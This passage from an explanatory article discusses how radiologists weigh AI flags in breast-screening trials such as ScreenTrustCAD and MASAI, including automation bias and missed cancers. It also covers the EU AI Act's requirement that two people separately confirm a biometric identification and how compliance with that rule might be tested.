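The loss fell almost entirely on future cancers, which the original screening had missed. The panels rejected a larger share of these when the AI had helped to flag them. According to counts worked back from the published percentages, the AI and the first reader together flagged 124 future cancers, and the panels kept 31, or 25 per cent. Two human readers together flagged 51, and the panels kept 21, or 41 per cent.

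In all, panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. That number overstates how many cancers the panels could have caught by following the AI. Experts had marked the cancer's true position in 84 of these cases. In 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place, so the panel was right to reject the mark. In 24 the AI had marked only the cancer, and these are the clearest cases of panels rejecting good advice. Readers had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, and said those images had influenced about two thirds of the decisions. They may have dismissed a mark because the same spot had looked the same three years earlier.

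Programmes can try to correct for this. In a British trial described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, images that only the AI had flagged went to an extra panel of two or three senior readers. The researchers told these readers to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer.

### Is it the label or the image?

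Neither study can separate distrust of a machine from a sensible response to the kind of image that a machine flags. Doing so requires hiding whether a flag came from a machine or a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. One random draw decided whether the first reading came from an AI or a radiologist, and another decided whether the second reader knew which. Marks from both sources looked identical on the screen.

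After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds that the second reader reached the correct answer were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. Most of this difference came from second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. Distrust of the AI can't be the whole reason, because in half of the cases the second readers did not know the source of the first reading. Some of the AI's mistakes were probably easier to recognise. Second readers rejected 63 per cent of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those over benign masses.

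Second readers also corrected more first readings when they knew who or what had made them (19.1 per cent) than when they did not (13.6 per cent). They dismissed 13 correct findings, and the paper's abstract attributes all 13 to the AI.

In the published counts for both kinds of first reader combined, second readers cleared 193 of 394 false alarms (49 per cent) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38 per cent). Unlike a false alarm, a missed cancer puts no box on the screen for someone to question, just as Skitka's aid gave no alert for the events it missed.

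### When the AI sees nothing

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study from the University of Nottingham in which ten readers, working alone, judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, and eye-tracking showed that they looked a little less closely. On healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, the readers did better with AI, clearing 39 per cent compared with 21 per cent without it.

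These ten people were misled far more easily when the AI failed to flag a cancer than when it raised a false alarm. The unaided round always came first and the cases were unusually hard, so the size of the drop in their performance may not carry over to a clinic. If the AI flagged nothing, two such readers could easily miss the same cancer. ScreenTrustCAD avoided this by hiding the AI's verdict until the discussion, and its radiologists found 23 cancers that the AI had not flagged.

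MASAI, a trial in Skåne, did the opposite and tried to use the bias that AI introduces. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that an image was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that it was high-risk. The AI scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored below 10, and two read the rest, about 7 per cent of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each image without AI. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

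The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and its follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Each group had about 53,000 women.

| | With AI, mostly one radiologist | Two radiologists, no AI |
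|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the programme found 29 per cent more cancers from 44 per cent fewer readings. Cancers that appear between screenings are the best available count of missed cancers, and they were no more common with AI. About 82 women had one with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 76 extra cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused trouble for years.

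The radiologists did not always follow the AI. The researchers told them to recall women whose images scored in the top 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women. Among the first 80,000 women, 72 per cent of those recalled from this group had cancer.

Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still grow as people come to believe that the AI is safe. Hernström and colleagues noticed that detection with AI improved as the trial went on, and think radiologists may have come to trust it more after seeing the results for the women they recalled. Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, these radiologists got feedback, at least on recalls. If they dismissed a cancer, they would learn of it much later, if at all.

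### What the trials leave unanswered about a second person

MASAI added the AI and removed the second reader from most images at the same time, so it does not establish that one person with an AI is as good as two people, or better. Testing the effect of the second person would require giving everyone the same AI and randomly assigning one or two radiologists to read each image, which none of these screening studies did.

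The AI's scores also determined which images had only one reader. Among the first 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, so a second reader would have had very little to catch. The result supports using the second person's time on the images most likely to show cancer, but it provides little evidence about a committee that faces ten equally difficult decisions.

The radiologists in these trials were also unusual. ScreenTrustCAD had 11 from one hospital, with a median of 17 years' experience, and MASAI had 16 who all read at one unit. Colleagues like these have discussed thousands of images together and may know whose suspicions usually turn out to be right. They had no such history with the AI, which could explain why they took a colleague's flag more seriously. A panel of strangers, or of people who had used the software for ten years, might weigh the AI's flags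 against a colleague's quite differently.

### Two people for a biometric match

In the EU, the two-person rule for biometric identification comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of systems classed as high-risk. Under the article, the people overseeing these systems must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name, and to disregard or reverse a system's output.

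Paragraph 5 of Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, which means picking people out, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. In the European Commission's online text, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

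The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the copy of the EU AI Act kept by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of biometric identification, so the requirement's effect will depend heavily on how many governments use this exception.

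The rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed it (summarised by the law firm Cooley). The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### What "separately" secures

Both people must confirm the match, so a single objection stops it, whereas in double reading a single suspicion moves a case forward. The rule protects people whom a system has wrongly matched, but it also causes some correct matches to be rejected. It does nothing for people whom the system fails to recognise, because there is no identification to verify. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, radiologists looked at every image regardless of the AI's result.

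An invented example shows how much the protection from a second examiner depends on the two judging independently. A camera system scans a crowd and reports 110 matches with a watch list, 100 wrong and 10 right. Each examiner accepts 30 per cent of the wrong matches and 90 per cent of the right ones. In the last row, both examiners defer to the system on the same 20 wrong matches.

| Who checks | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
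|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Two, erring independently | 9 | 8 | 53% |
| Two, deferring on the same 20 | 21 | 8 | 72% |

Even after two independent examiners check the results, wrong matches still outnumber right ones in this case, because the system produced ten wrong matches for every right one. If both examiners tend to defer to the system, adding the second changes little.

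"Separately" rules out one person signing for two, and probably also a meeting that produces a single joint answer. It does not settle whether the second person may see the first one's verdict, or whether either must compare the faces before learning the system's conclusion. According to the Mishcon de Reya copy, Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that an automatic record of the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

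Examiners who check face matches may not be as sceptical of AI as the screening panels were. When a panel in Stockholm saw an image that only the AI had flagged, it knew that two colleagues had already looked and found nothing. A face examiner starts with the machine's match and has no earlier human opinion to weigh against it. That is closer to the position of Skitka's students, who followed most of their aid's wrong instructions.

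How regulators test compliance will therefore matter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Two names in a log would satisfy a checklist, even if the second person clicked "confirm" two seconds after the first. An experiment could mix known wrong matches into the examiners' ordinary work and count how many both examiners confirm. It could also compare pairs who see the system's score and each other's verdicts with pairs in which each examiner must first judge the two photographs alone.
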